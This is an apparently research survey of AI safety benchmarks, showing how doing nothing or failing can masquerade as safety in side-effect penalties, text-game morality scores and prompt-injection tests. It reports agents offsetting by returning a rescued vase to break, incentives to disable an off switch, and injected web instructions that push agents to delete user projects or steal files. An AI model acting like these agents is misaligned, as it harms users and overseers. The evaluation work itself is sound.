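If a safety-only benchmark counts inaction as safe, an agent that does nothing gets the best possible score, and nothing else in the results shows that it did nothing. In 26 of the 40 benchmarks, agents also have only a small, fixed set of tools, so a low harm score may partly reflect what the agent was unable to do.

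The survey also ran 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. It compared the four rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models identically and 0 when there is no overall agreement. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so the check found no evidence that the rankings agree.

That number may be unreliable. It covers the 11 models with complete results, and ten of them tied at zero successful attacks on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could barely rank them. The AgentDojo results are also surprising, because three of the strongest models have a 100% attack success rate. If those results were mistakenly reported on a reversed scale, the rankings would agree more closely than calculated.

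Correlations across a small group of models can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

Some disagreement is also to be expected, because refusing a criminal request and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills, so a developer worried about hidden instructions cannot rely on a good AgentHarm score. The survey recommends that new benchmarks report how often agents refuse harmless tasks, and that they compare the safety of models that are equally useful on ordinary tasks. A do-nothing agent would fail that comparison because no useful model would match its level of usefulness.

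## What happens to side effects when an agent stops doing its task?

To prevent side effects, some researchers subtract a penalty from a learning agent's reward when it changes its environment. If the penalty is heavy enough, the agent scores best by giving up the task. It then causes almost no side effects, as long as it stands still and nothing in the environment depends on it. But an agent that fails at its task and keeps moving can cause as many side effects as a successful one, or more.

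### Three baselines

To penalise side effects, a designer needs a baseline state to compare with the current one, and a way to measure the difference. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds, scoring each agent from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired one.

The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began. Any later change counts against the agent, even if something else caused it. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. They tested three penalties with this baseline, and agents trained with two of them scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

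The inaction baseline, the state the environment would have reached without the agent, removes this problem because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can give agents a reason to undo what they were rewarded for doing. When the belt carries a vase that would break at the end, the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Several of the penalised agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*.

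The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the environment would have reached if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. With this baseline, an agent that saves a vase from a conveyor belt is penalized once for doing so and has no reason to put the vase back. Because some effects are delayed, the designer also has to simulate what would happen next if the agent stopped acting. Otherwise, an agent could put a vase on the belt without penalty, since the vase would still be whole one step later.

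Under this baseline, the agent gets no credit for preventing a delayed harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the wind would then knock over a vase, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it.

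### Measuring the difference

Krakovna and colleagues measure how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

relative reachability penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s, and 0 if it can't. Ignoring the coin, the six-square floor has 11 states, with five possible robot positions when the vase is whole and six when it's broken. The robot can reach all 11 states while the vase is whole, but only six once it breaks the vase, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. Taking the careful route and doing nothing both have a penalty of 0.

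A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could still achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a set of extra goals, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i after taking action a in state s:

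penalty(s, a) = sum over all goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

The penalty covers gains as well as losses, which gives the agent less reason to disable its off switch. In one of the study's five grid worlds, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave the task unfinished. The full method, with the stepwise baseline, produced the best outcome in all five worlds. With the starting-state baseline, the agent interfered with a moving pallet, and with the ordinary inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt.

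If the action a is "nothing", the two terms in the formula are equal, so the penalty is zero. Turner and colleagues intended this, and it works well when the environment is safe without the agent.

### When doing nothing is the harm

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes an agent that uses the stepwise baseline while driving a car. If the agent stopped acting, the car would crash, so the crash is the baseline. The agent may conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice.

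Suppose keeping the car on the road earns a reward of 1, and the measured difference between a safe car and a crashed one is also 1. If the designer multiplies that difference by a weight λ and subtracts it from the reward for steering, steering scores 1 − λ and letting go scores 0, so the agent lets go when λ is above 1.

A baseline that includes a disaster can also hide smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it too. Lindner and colleagues note that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same weakness if the agent takes over from a human when the car is already moving.

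One solution is to replace "nothing" with a safe default, such as following the road. This requires knowledge of the task, and Lindner and colleagues call the general problem unsolved for systems that need continuous control. Another solution is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent, as Marklund and colleagues do when they define baseline value. A human would presumably have been driving instead, so the crash would count as harm. They also mention Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to compare the agent with one that always delegates to a human. For a car, this would be a sensible default only if the human was ready to take over.

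### Why a penalty can make inaction optimal

Inaction can be the best choice even when the baseline is harmless. Suppose an agent maximises R − λD, where R is its reward, D is the measured difference from the baseline and λ is the penalty weight. A careless plan has R = 3 and D = 2, a careful plan has R = 2 and D = 0.5, and doing nothing has R = 0 and D = 0. One agent has found only the careless plan, while a more capable agent has found both plans.

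| λ | Careless plan scores | Careful plan scores | Less capable agent | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | Careless, D = 2 | Careless, D = 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Careless, D = 2 | Careful, D = 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | Nothing, D = 0 | Careful, D = 0.5 |
| 5 | −7 | −0.5 | Nothing, D = 0 | Nothing, D = 0 |

The less capable agent stops working when λ passes 1.5, because its only plan then scores below zero. The more capable agent switches to the careful plan when λ passes 2/3 and keeps working until λ reaches 4. Between 1.5 and 4, the less capable agent has the better harm score, 0 against 0.5, because it can't find a plan worth the penalty.

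Turner and colleagues saw the same effect in their grid worlds. Whenever λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching it earned 1 point but ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue none of the extra goals. Before scaling, the penalty therefore equaled the agent's entire ability to pursue them. The method divides the penalty by that same amount and multiplies it by λ, so the final penalty was exactly λ and the net score was 1 − λ.

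They suggest that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its task, which would reduce the risk of deploying a careless agent. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range of λ can be so small that the agent goes straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the example, the less capable agent has no useful range, and lowering λ from 1.6 to 1.4 takes D from 0 to 2. The more capable agent has a wide useful range, from 2/3 to 4. The method is therefore least reliable with agents that have not learned to do the task carefully.

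More skill does not always solve the problem. In a chaotic environment, even ordinary movements eventually change many details, such as the weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent able to predict these changes would find a large D for nearly every action, and so have a stronger incentive to do nothing. They recommend a measure of D that separates harmful changes from neutral ones. They don't recommend making agents worse at prediction, because agents need it to avoid real harm.

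### The SafeLife experiments

Wainwright and Eckersley tested a side-effect penalty in an environment much larger than the grid worlds. Their agents were small neural networks, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show several ways an agent can fail under a penalty.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead and its neighbours determine what happens to it next. The agent moves around the grid and can add or remove living cells. It earns three points for each new living cell in a marked goal area, one for each unwanted red cell it removes and one for reaching the exit. Green patterns are worth no points but are easily disrupted. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which produce yellow cells at random.

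The harm score compares the grid after the agent's run with the inaction baseline. Random and chaotic levels have no single inaction state, so the test samples 1,000 states with the agent's changes and 1,000 without them, then estimates how far cells would have to move to turn one average pattern into the other. A do-nothing agent scores exactly 0 on a level with no random elements, but it would score about 0.1 on yellow cells because two samples of a random process always differ a little.

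The penalty used in training was simpler and didn't require simulating the world without the agent. An agent lost λ points for each cell that differed from the starting state, not counting its goals and its own position, and got the points back if it restored the cell. Wainwright and Eckersley wanted the training penalty to differ from the test measure so that agents could not simply learn the test.

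The test set had 100 fixed levels of each type, and the agents played each level ten times. The table gives the averages. Performance is the share of the task completed, and lower side-effect scores are better. Episodes ended after about 1,000 steps if the agent had not left the level.

| Task | λ | Performance | Steps | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create, static | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 | – |
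| | 0.5 | 0.48 | 569 | 0.33 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 | – |
| | 1.5 | 0.26 | 980 | 0.13 | – |
| | 2.0 | 0.27 | 978 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove, static | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 | – |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 87 | 0.21 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 | – |
| | 1.5 | 0.49 | 566 | 0.12 | – |
| | 2.0 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 | – |
| Create, random | 0 | 0.48 | 867 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.39 | 999 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
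| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 996 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1,001 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Remove, random | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On static levels, heavier penalties generally reduced both performance and side effects, partly because the penalty for a move could exceed its reward. With λ at 1.5, a move that removed one red cell but disturbed one other cell would lose half a point overall.

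On random levels with λ at 1.5, performance fell to 0.03 for creation and 0.01 for removal, while green side effects fell to 0.07 and 0.01. These two agents are the safest in the table by green side effects alone, but they achieved almost nothing. The removal agent's yellow score of 0.11 is close to what a do-nothing agent would get. The creation agent's yellow score was 0.27, so it probably did more than stand still.

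Wainwright and Eckersley write that agents that reach the step limit have become "too conservative or too inept" to finish the level. Episode length doesn't show which of these explains why these agents failed. An agent has to complete half of its task before it can leave, so an agent that holds back and one that doesn't know what to do both run out of time.

A third possibility, on random levels, is that the agent avoids moving on to another level. The spawners keep producing new cells, so the agent incurs a large penalty soon after a level begins. With λ at 0.5, the removal agent completed 70% of its task but stayed for an average of 988 steps, compared with 131 for the agent trained without a penalty.

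The same removal agent had the highest yellow score in the table, 0.91, up from 0.09 without the penalty. Newly grown yellow cells differed from the starting state, so the penalty gave the agent an incentive to destroy them. This is the same kind of interference as taking the sushi off the belt. Anyone who looked only at the green score would have seen a small improvement, from 0.28 to 0.23.

### Agents that fail and still cause damage

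In the SafeLife results, less success also did not always mean less harm. Agents acted almost at random at the start of training, and their side effects fell by 30% to 50% as they learned to focus on their goals. Further training made them more efficient but no safer.

The likely reason is that an untrained agent spends longer wandering among the fragile patterns. According to Wainwright and Eckersley, even a random agent can complete the removal task given enough time. The trained agent needed an average of only 69 steps on static levels.

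In the navigation levels, the agent only has to reach the exit. Agents did so in 64% of runs without a penalty, 6.7% with a penalty of λ = 0.1, and 3.4% with λ = 0.2. Green side effects did not fall. They were 0.62 without a penalty, 0.65 at λ = 0.1, and 0.75 at λ = 0.2. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that failure made the agents less harmful.

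These agents had no memory and easily got caught in loops when they met an obstacle. Their episodes lasted about twice as long as the unpenalised agent's, at 968 and 980 steps compared with 473. A stuck agent that keeps moving can go on disturbing the patterns around it, whereas a do-nothing agent would leave them alone. Both would score about the same on task success.

### What later research added

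*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, using a single extra goal generated automatically from a compressed version of what the agent saw. On creation levels with spawners, this agent earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. Inactivity can't explain the drop in side effects, because the agent did more of its task.

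The method worked less well elsewhere. On one removal task, it cut side effects by only a quarter. On static creation levels with more green cells, it cut them to 63% but also earned less reward. The agents were tested on the levels they had trained on, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the 2019 table. A simple penalty for changing the starting state did badly again on levels with spawners, where the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

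Turner and colleagues also found that an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early in training chooses inaction, because it has no time to adapt. In the earlier example, it would stop before finding the careful plan. They therefore raised λ gradually, but at the highest final values the agent still stopped moving entirely.

The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it partly because it does not penalize inaction, the same property that causes trouble for the driver.

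Recent benchmarks for language-model agents look for side effects in records and files. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares a service's data before and after a task, lists every row the agent added, deleted or changed, and checks the list against the changes the task called for. This is a starting-state baseline with a list of permitted changes. It avoids the sushi problem as long as nothing else alters the data during the test.

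*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) checked for such outside changes by running the same actions in five copies of its environment. Only the timestamps differed, so the scoring ignores them. Any other change the task's author did not declare counts as damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks both whether the final state is right and whether the user authorised every step that changed something. Checking each step can catch a harmful change that the agent later reverses, which a comparison of the first and last states would miss.

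These methods can still give a do-nothing agent a perfect score for avoiding damage, so task design matters too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) uses harmless programming tasks that an agent can always complete without going beyond what the user asked for. Doing nothing is therefore no safer than doing the work properly.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) measures task success separately from damage, and also counts destructive commands that failed. If the database refuses an agent's command to delete records, the agent may do no more damage than one that never acted, but the attempt is still counted in the agent's results.

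## How do random agents score in games that count immoral acts?

Researchers have labelled the immoral acts in two large sets of text games and compared random agents with others on points and harm. The random agent has a lower raw harm count than an agent trained to collect points. In one set, its count is also far lower than that of a human expert who finishes every game, but the random agent makes almost no progress. Dividing harm by progress reverses the order, though this ratio also has serious faults.

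### Counting immoral acts in Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks and colleagues built the older set, Jiminy Cricket, in 2021 from 25 text adventures by Infocom, a games company of the 1980s. The player reads a scene description and types a command, such as "go west". The games award points for solving puzzles and making progress, and they often carry no penalty for cruelty or even reward it. In expert playthroughs written to reach the maximum score, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by the researchers' labels.

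A group of students made the labels by reading more than 400,000 lines of source code over six months and marking every place where something morally relevant could happen. Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and its severity on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is rated 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. A failed attempt is rated one point lower, with a minimum of 1. Two annotators who separately labelled the same 42 scenarios agreed on severity 95% of the time.

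An agent's immorality score for an episode is the sum of the degrees of all its acts that were bad for others. Three trespasses therefore count as much as one murder, though Hendrycks and colleagues note that other users could give murder a much greater weight. Progress is the share of the remaining points that the agent collects:

percent completion = 100 × (final score − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score)

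The random agent and CALM, the strongest text-game agent of its kind at the time, both choose from commands that a language model proposes, and both can take up to 100 actions per episode. Only CALM uses the game's points to learn which commands to choose, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of learning to score.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave CALM an "artificial conscience", a second language model that flags immoral commands so that the agent avoids them. Another version uses the true labels to avoid immoral commands. NAIL is an older agent that follows hand-written rules.

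| Agent | Immorality | Percent completion | Immorality per percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| NAIL | 2.59 | 0.88 | 2.96 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| CALM with conscience | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| CALM with true labels | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

### Why the order reverses

The random agent has the lowest raw immorality, followed by CALM, and the human expert has by far the highest. The order reverses in the last column, which Hendrycks and colleagues call *relative immorality*. The expert does about five times as much harm as the random agent but makes 114 times as much progress, so the expert's harm per percent of progress is far lower. CALM does 14% more harm than the random agent but makes about four times as much progress.

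The expert's count is high partly because finishing a game takes many more actions and leads through many more situations, and partly because some points require immoral acts. But the expert does less harm than the random agent in two detective games, Deadline and The Witness. In Deadline, the expert reaches the full score with no immorality, while the random agent averages 6.92 for immorality and completes 0.02%.

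The raw difference in harm between the random agent and CALM depends heavily on two games. Most of CALM's extra harm came from Starcross and Moonmist, and without them the random agent would average 2.60 and CALM 2.53. Across all the games, CALM did more harm than the random agent in 15, less in nine, and the same amount in one. Learning to score earned CALM many more points but had no consistent effect on how much harm it did.

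### Starting partway through a game

Text-game agents tend to get stuck early, so a test that always starts at the beginning covers only a few of the labelled situations. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also followed the expert's moves for the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a game before handing control to the agent. With all five starting points, CALM encountered 3.4 times as many unique labelled situations as it did from the beginning alone.

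This gives a weak agent opportunities it couldn't have reached by itself, so getting lost in the opening scenes can no longer explain all of its low harm. But it doesn't make the agent act any better once it gets there. The random agent still collected less than 2% of the remaining points from every starting point, and its immorality was no higher in the later parts of the games.

| Starting point | Random: immorality | Random: completion | Random: ratio | Expert: immorality | Expert: ratio |
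|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.17 | 0.96 | 3.30 | 22.76 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 3.12 | 1.49 | 2.09 | 17.96 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 3.34 | 0.45 | 7.40 | 14.44 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 1.72 | 0.15 | 11.66 | 9.92 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 2.41 | 0.82 | 2.94 | 5.52 | 0.06 |

The expert's immorality score of 14.12 in the earlier table is the average of these five rows, four of which cover only part of a game. The average for a complete playthrough is 22.76.

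### Where the ratio fails

Relative immorality becomes unstable when progress is close to zero. The random agent did the least harm from the 60% starting point, but its relative immorality there was the worst of the five, at 11.66, because it completed only 0.15% of what remained. Another 0.15 percentage points of progress would have halved the ratio with no change in the agent's conduct. In The Lurking Horror, the random agent's completion rounds to zero, so the ratio is either enormous or undefined. The ratio is also undefined for an agent that does nothing, since it causes no harm and makes no progress.

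The ratio of immorality to progress is even more misleading when progress is negative. *Playing With AI* (2026), a test of chatbots on Zork I, reports that the game deducts points when the player regresses. The random agent averaged −1.22% completion in Zork I. In Starcross, the random agent, CALM and CALM with a conscience all finished slightly below zero. Dividing their immorality by their progress gives about −43 for the random agent, −120 for CALM and −9 for CALM with a conscience. If a lower ratio is better, CALM ranks best, although it did by far the most harm of the three. Hendrycks and colleagues leave the ratio blank when average progress is not positive, as they did for NAIL from the 60% and 80% starting points.

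The ratio can also favour an agent that scores well but does a lot of harm, because each additional harm raises the ratio less when the agent's score is higher. A player who finished the game with an immorality of 50, equivalent to almost 17 murders, would have a ratio of 0.50 and rank just ahead of CALM with a conscience. One more murder per episode that earned no points would raise CALM's ratio from 0.85 to 1.67, but the expert's only from 0.14 to 0.17.

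The expert's ratio falls from 0.23 to 0.06 as the starting point moves later, even though the expert follows the same walkthrough. The expert always completes 100% of what remains, but a later start leaves fewer moves in which to do harm. Ratios from different starting points are therefore not comparable.

### Stopping every agent after the same number of actions

A developer can always reduce an agent's harm by stopping it sooner. To test whether the conscience did better than that, Hendrycks and colleagues recalculated both scores as if every episode had ended early, for every number of actions up to the limit. At each cut-off, CALM with a conscience had done less harm than CALM alone. It also had a better trade-off between harm and progress than CALM could get by stopping early.

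The same analysis found that the trained agents earned most of their points early in an episode, while their immorality rose at a nearly constant rate, so the last few points came with the most harm per point. Hendrycks and colleagues describe relative immorality as the immorality added by one more percent of progress, but it is an average over the whole episode, and the next percent would usually add more than that.

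Two agents that take the same number of actions may not have the same number of opportunities to do harm. One may spend a hundred actions walking into walls while the other explores half the map. But CALM made almost the same progress with and without the conscience (3.68% and 3.64%), so inactivity can't explain the difference in harm.

That difference was a 39% reduction in immorality, from 3.13 to 1.90. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its table. The larger figure probably comes from dividing the drop by the new score instead of the old one. The paper seems to make the same mistake with running time, reporting a fall from 5.04 to 3.95 hours as 28% instead of 22%.

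### Newer language models in the same games

In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the same 25 games but measured progress differently. They marked the essential steps in each game and recorded the highest share of them that a model had completed at any time, so progress can't be negative. Each model played for up to 500 turns and could return to any earlier point in the game. The table shows some of the results for models that weren't given the games' official hint booklets.

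| Model | Progress | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.7% | 22.8 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 17.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 11.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 18.7 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 30.4 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 17.2 |

Llama 4 Scout made the least progress and did the least harm of the 22 models tested, so its low harm score is weak evidence of restraint. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also made little progress and did more harm than GPT-5. The most informative comparisons are between models that made similar progress, because their harm scores can be compared directly and a difference can't be explained by one model getting stuck sooner. In two such pairs, GPT-4.1 did 36% less harm than Grok 3 mini, and o3 did 38% less than Grok 4.

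The length of a run can change which model looks safer. After 500 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly lower harm score than GPT-5, at 15.9 against 17.2. After 800 steps, its score was much higher, at 39.8 against 26.2, although both models had progressed only a few percentage points further. Phan and colleagues recommend dividing harm by the number of steps when runs differ in length. By that measure, GPT-5 stayed at about 0.03 per step, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.03 to 0.05. However, an agent can lower its harm per step by padding the run with harmless commands such as "look".

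The published results include no random agent. Starting from the beginning of a game, the 2021 random agent reached an immorality of 3.17 in at most 100 actions. At the same rate, it would reach about 16 in 500 actions, close to the scores of several of these models. This is a rough guess, because the two tests have different rules and the random agent might end up repeating itself. Still, it suggests that the harm scores would be easier to interpret if the results included a random agent.

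TextQuests harm is also one of six tests averaged in the Risk Index, a wider safety ranking described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Performance in text adventures counts towards a separate capabilities index. A model that did little harm because it got stuck would look safer on the Risk Index, and a reader would have to check the capabilities index to find out why.

### Choosing from a menu in MACHIAVELLI

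In MACHIAVELLI's games, the agent picks from a list of choices in each scene that calls for a decision, so it can't type gibberish or refuse to move. A random agent gets through a good deal of the story and collects about 12% of the available points. It also commits many violations, because the lists contain plenty of lies, thefts and fights.

Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of the benchmark's 30 test games. They left out two very long games and chose the ones that best covered ten kinds of violation, including deception, stealing and killing. The results therefore describe games with many kinds of wrongdoing. Each agent played ten runs, while the random agent's reference score of 100 is an average over 1,000 runs.

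The reward-trained agent was trained on each game for 50,000 steps with only points as its reward. A second version was trained with a conscience term that lowered the value of choices a language model flagged as harmful. The Llama agent is Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, prompted to be good and moral.

The steered agents combine the reward-trained agent's choices with the predictions of a classifier that detects one kind of violation. Half steering gives the two equal weight, and full steering uses only the classifier. The *oracle* uses the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions.

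| Agent | Points (%) | Total violations (random = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 |
| Reward-trained | 29.67 | 162 |
| Trained with a conscience term | 27.65 | 106 |
| Llama 2 7B, ethical prompt | 12.39 | 97 |
| Half steering | 15.6 ± 0.5 | 100 ± 4.0 |
| Full steering | 11.9 ± 1.2 | 95 ± 10.1 |
| Oracle | 13.1 ± 1.2 | 82 ± 3.9 |

### What the ± figures measure

The ± figures are standard deviations across agents. Each steered or oracle agent tries to avoid only one kind of act, so Mujtaba and colleagues ran a separate agent for each kind and averaged their totals. An entry of 95 ± 10.1 means that total violations varied by about 10 depending on whether the agent was avoiding deception, killing or something else. The ± doesn't measure how much the result would change with another ten runs or a different set of games. The other rows each describe a single agent and have no ±.

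Scores can vary widely between games. For killing, the reward-trained agent averaged 162 with a standard deviation of 190 across the ten games. The standard error is therefore about 60, so the agent's excess over random play on this measure could easily be due to chance. Mujtaba and colleagues do not report the standard deviation for total violations, so differences of a few points in the table are hard to trust.

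### Which agents differ from random play

The Llama agent's totals were close to those of a random agent, within half a percentage point on game points and about three on violations. Three other prompts gave similar results, with 11.9% to 12.8% of the points and violation scores of 98 to 104. Even with a prompt to pursue the game's goals that didn't mention ethics, the agent scored less than one percentage point above random play. The model showed no measurable skill at these games, so there is little reason to credit the ethical prompt for the violation score of 97.

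Full steering also matches random play on points, and its total violations are only 5 lower. The match on points is expected because the classifier doesn't use the game's rewards, and the agent picks at random whenever the classifier doesn't distinguish between the options.

Steering clearly reduced the specific violations it targeted. An agent steered away from killing scored 50 for killing, with a standard error of about 10, and one steered away from intending harm scored 47 for intending harm, with a standard error of about 3. Their total violations fell much less because they kept committing other violations, and the games often offer a milder wrong, such as a lie, as the alternative to a killing.

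Mujtaba and colleagues report that half steering lowers the reward-trained agent's violation score by an average of 62 points, from 162 to 100. The random agent also scores 100, and the steered agent loses about four-fifths of its advantage in game points over random play. Much of the reduction in total violations could therefore reflect a loss of skill, which is why reductions in harm should be compared with a reference agent.

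The agent trained with a conscience term kept 93% of the reward-trained agent's points and committed 35% fewer violations. No other agent in the table combines a large drop in violations with most of the original skill. On violations alone, however, it ranks below the random agent and the Llama agent, because its score of 106 is slightly higher than theirs. Comparing it with mixtures of random and reward-trained play would test its restraint more strictly.

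It is unclear how the agent with the conscience term reduced its violations. MACHIAVELLI adds up violations over a whole playthrough, so an agent that stays in the game longer has more chances to commit them. The reward-trained agent scored between 162 and 177 on total violations, seeking power and reducing other characters' wellbeing, while the agent with the conscience term scored 106 on all three. The second agent may have made better choices in all three categories, but shorter playthroughs could also explain such a uniform drop. Dividing the violations by the number of scenes visited, or stopping both agents after the same number of choices, would help separate the two explanations.

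### What the oracle shows

The oracle's score of 82 shows that an agent can commit fewer violations than random play while earning at least as many points. When the oracle tried to reduce only one kind of violation, its score for that kind was much lower, at 30 for killing and 16 for non-physical harm such as bullying. It couldn't reach zero on everything, partly because in some scenes every choice involves a violation.

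The oracle was not trying to win and collected less than half of the reward-trained agent's points, so it doesn't show that a skilled player could behave as well. According to Mujtaba and colleagues, some scenes require a violation before the player can progress or unlock an achievement. In Jiminy Cricket, the version of CALM that used the true labels did try to win, and it kept 96% of CALM's progress while doing 96% less harm. Almost none of CALM's immoral acts were therefore necessary for the points CALM earned. But those points were less than 4% of the total available, and the expert's playthroughs suggest that avoiding harm gets harder for an agent that finishes the games.

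## Do computer-use agents resist hostile instructions, or fail to carry them out?

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, email or forum post. The attack works if the agent follows the planted instructions, whether or not it also follows its user's.

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the agent fully achieves the attacker's goal. A low rate can mean that the agent ignored the planted instructions, or that it tried to follow them and failed, for example by getting lost in a settings menu. Agents tested in 2025 often tried and failed. Some later agents completed nearly every attack they began, so their rates are a better measure of whether they resisted.

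### Agents that followed the attacker and failed

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests web-browsing agents on private copies of the software site GitLab and a forum similar to Reddit. The user asks for something easy, such as a comment on a post, while an attacker plants text meant to make the agent do something damaging, such as delete the user's project. Each of the 21 attacker goals is paired with two user tasks and two ways of planting the text, for a total of 84 test cases.

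A script checks the final state of the site to see whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model also judges from the agent's reasoning and actions whether it abandoned the user's task and started to pursue the attacker's goal. The share of cases in which it did, whether or not it succeeded, is an *attempt rate*. The benchmark also records how often the agent finishes the user's task, which would reveal an agent that does nothing.

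Evtimov and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in several configurations. Some configurations had a system prompt that warned the model about instructions on web pages. Others used an *instruction hierarchy*, meaning the developer had trained the model to give text from tools less authority than the user's request.

| Agent | Attempt rate | Attack success rate | User's task completed |
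|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with warning | 17% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction hierarchy | 54% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 4% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 6% | 56% |
| o1, instruction hierarchy | 86% | 17% | 70% |

The first two agents both have an attack success rate of zero, but GPT-4o-mini began to follow the attacker about three times as often and completed far fewer of its user's tasks, so its zero mostly reflects limited ability. By contrast, o1 began 72 of the 84 attacks and completed 14.

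Evtimov and colleagues also labelled GPT-4o's actions step by step in a set of runs without the warning. In nearly half of the attacks, its first action served the attacker. It sometimes returned to the user's task, but it often got confused and clicked on something irrelevant. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". The models also did poorly on ordinary tasks on the same sites. The best model tested, o1, completed 21% of a harder set of tasks without attacks.

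### Attempts and completions on a desktop computer

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that control a whole desktop computer as well as a browser. Scripts checked whether each attack succeeded, and a language model judged whether the agent attempted it. In the main experiment's 864 test cases, the agent started on the page that held the planted text, because GPT-4o had often failed to find the page in early trials.

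| Agent | Attempt rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, without safety checks | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Operator without its checks completed almost the same share of attacks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted many more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also completed fewer attacks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but attempted more, so which of the two looks safer depends on the measure. These rates count a case if the agent attempted or completed the attack in any of three runs, so they are higher than single-run rates would be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attack in all three runs in only 21.6% of cases.

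The gap between attempts and completions was widest when the attacker's goal was difficult. On the forum, GPT-4o attempted 95% of the attacks on the integrity of the user's data and completed 90%. These attacks often needed only a simple action, such as deleting a file. It attempted 88% of the attacks to steal private files, which took many more steps, and completed none. The model and the site were the same in both cases, so the low completion rate for theft is weak evidence of caution. But agents had only ten steps in this experiment, and some might have completed the longer attacks with more.

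### What each rate can answer

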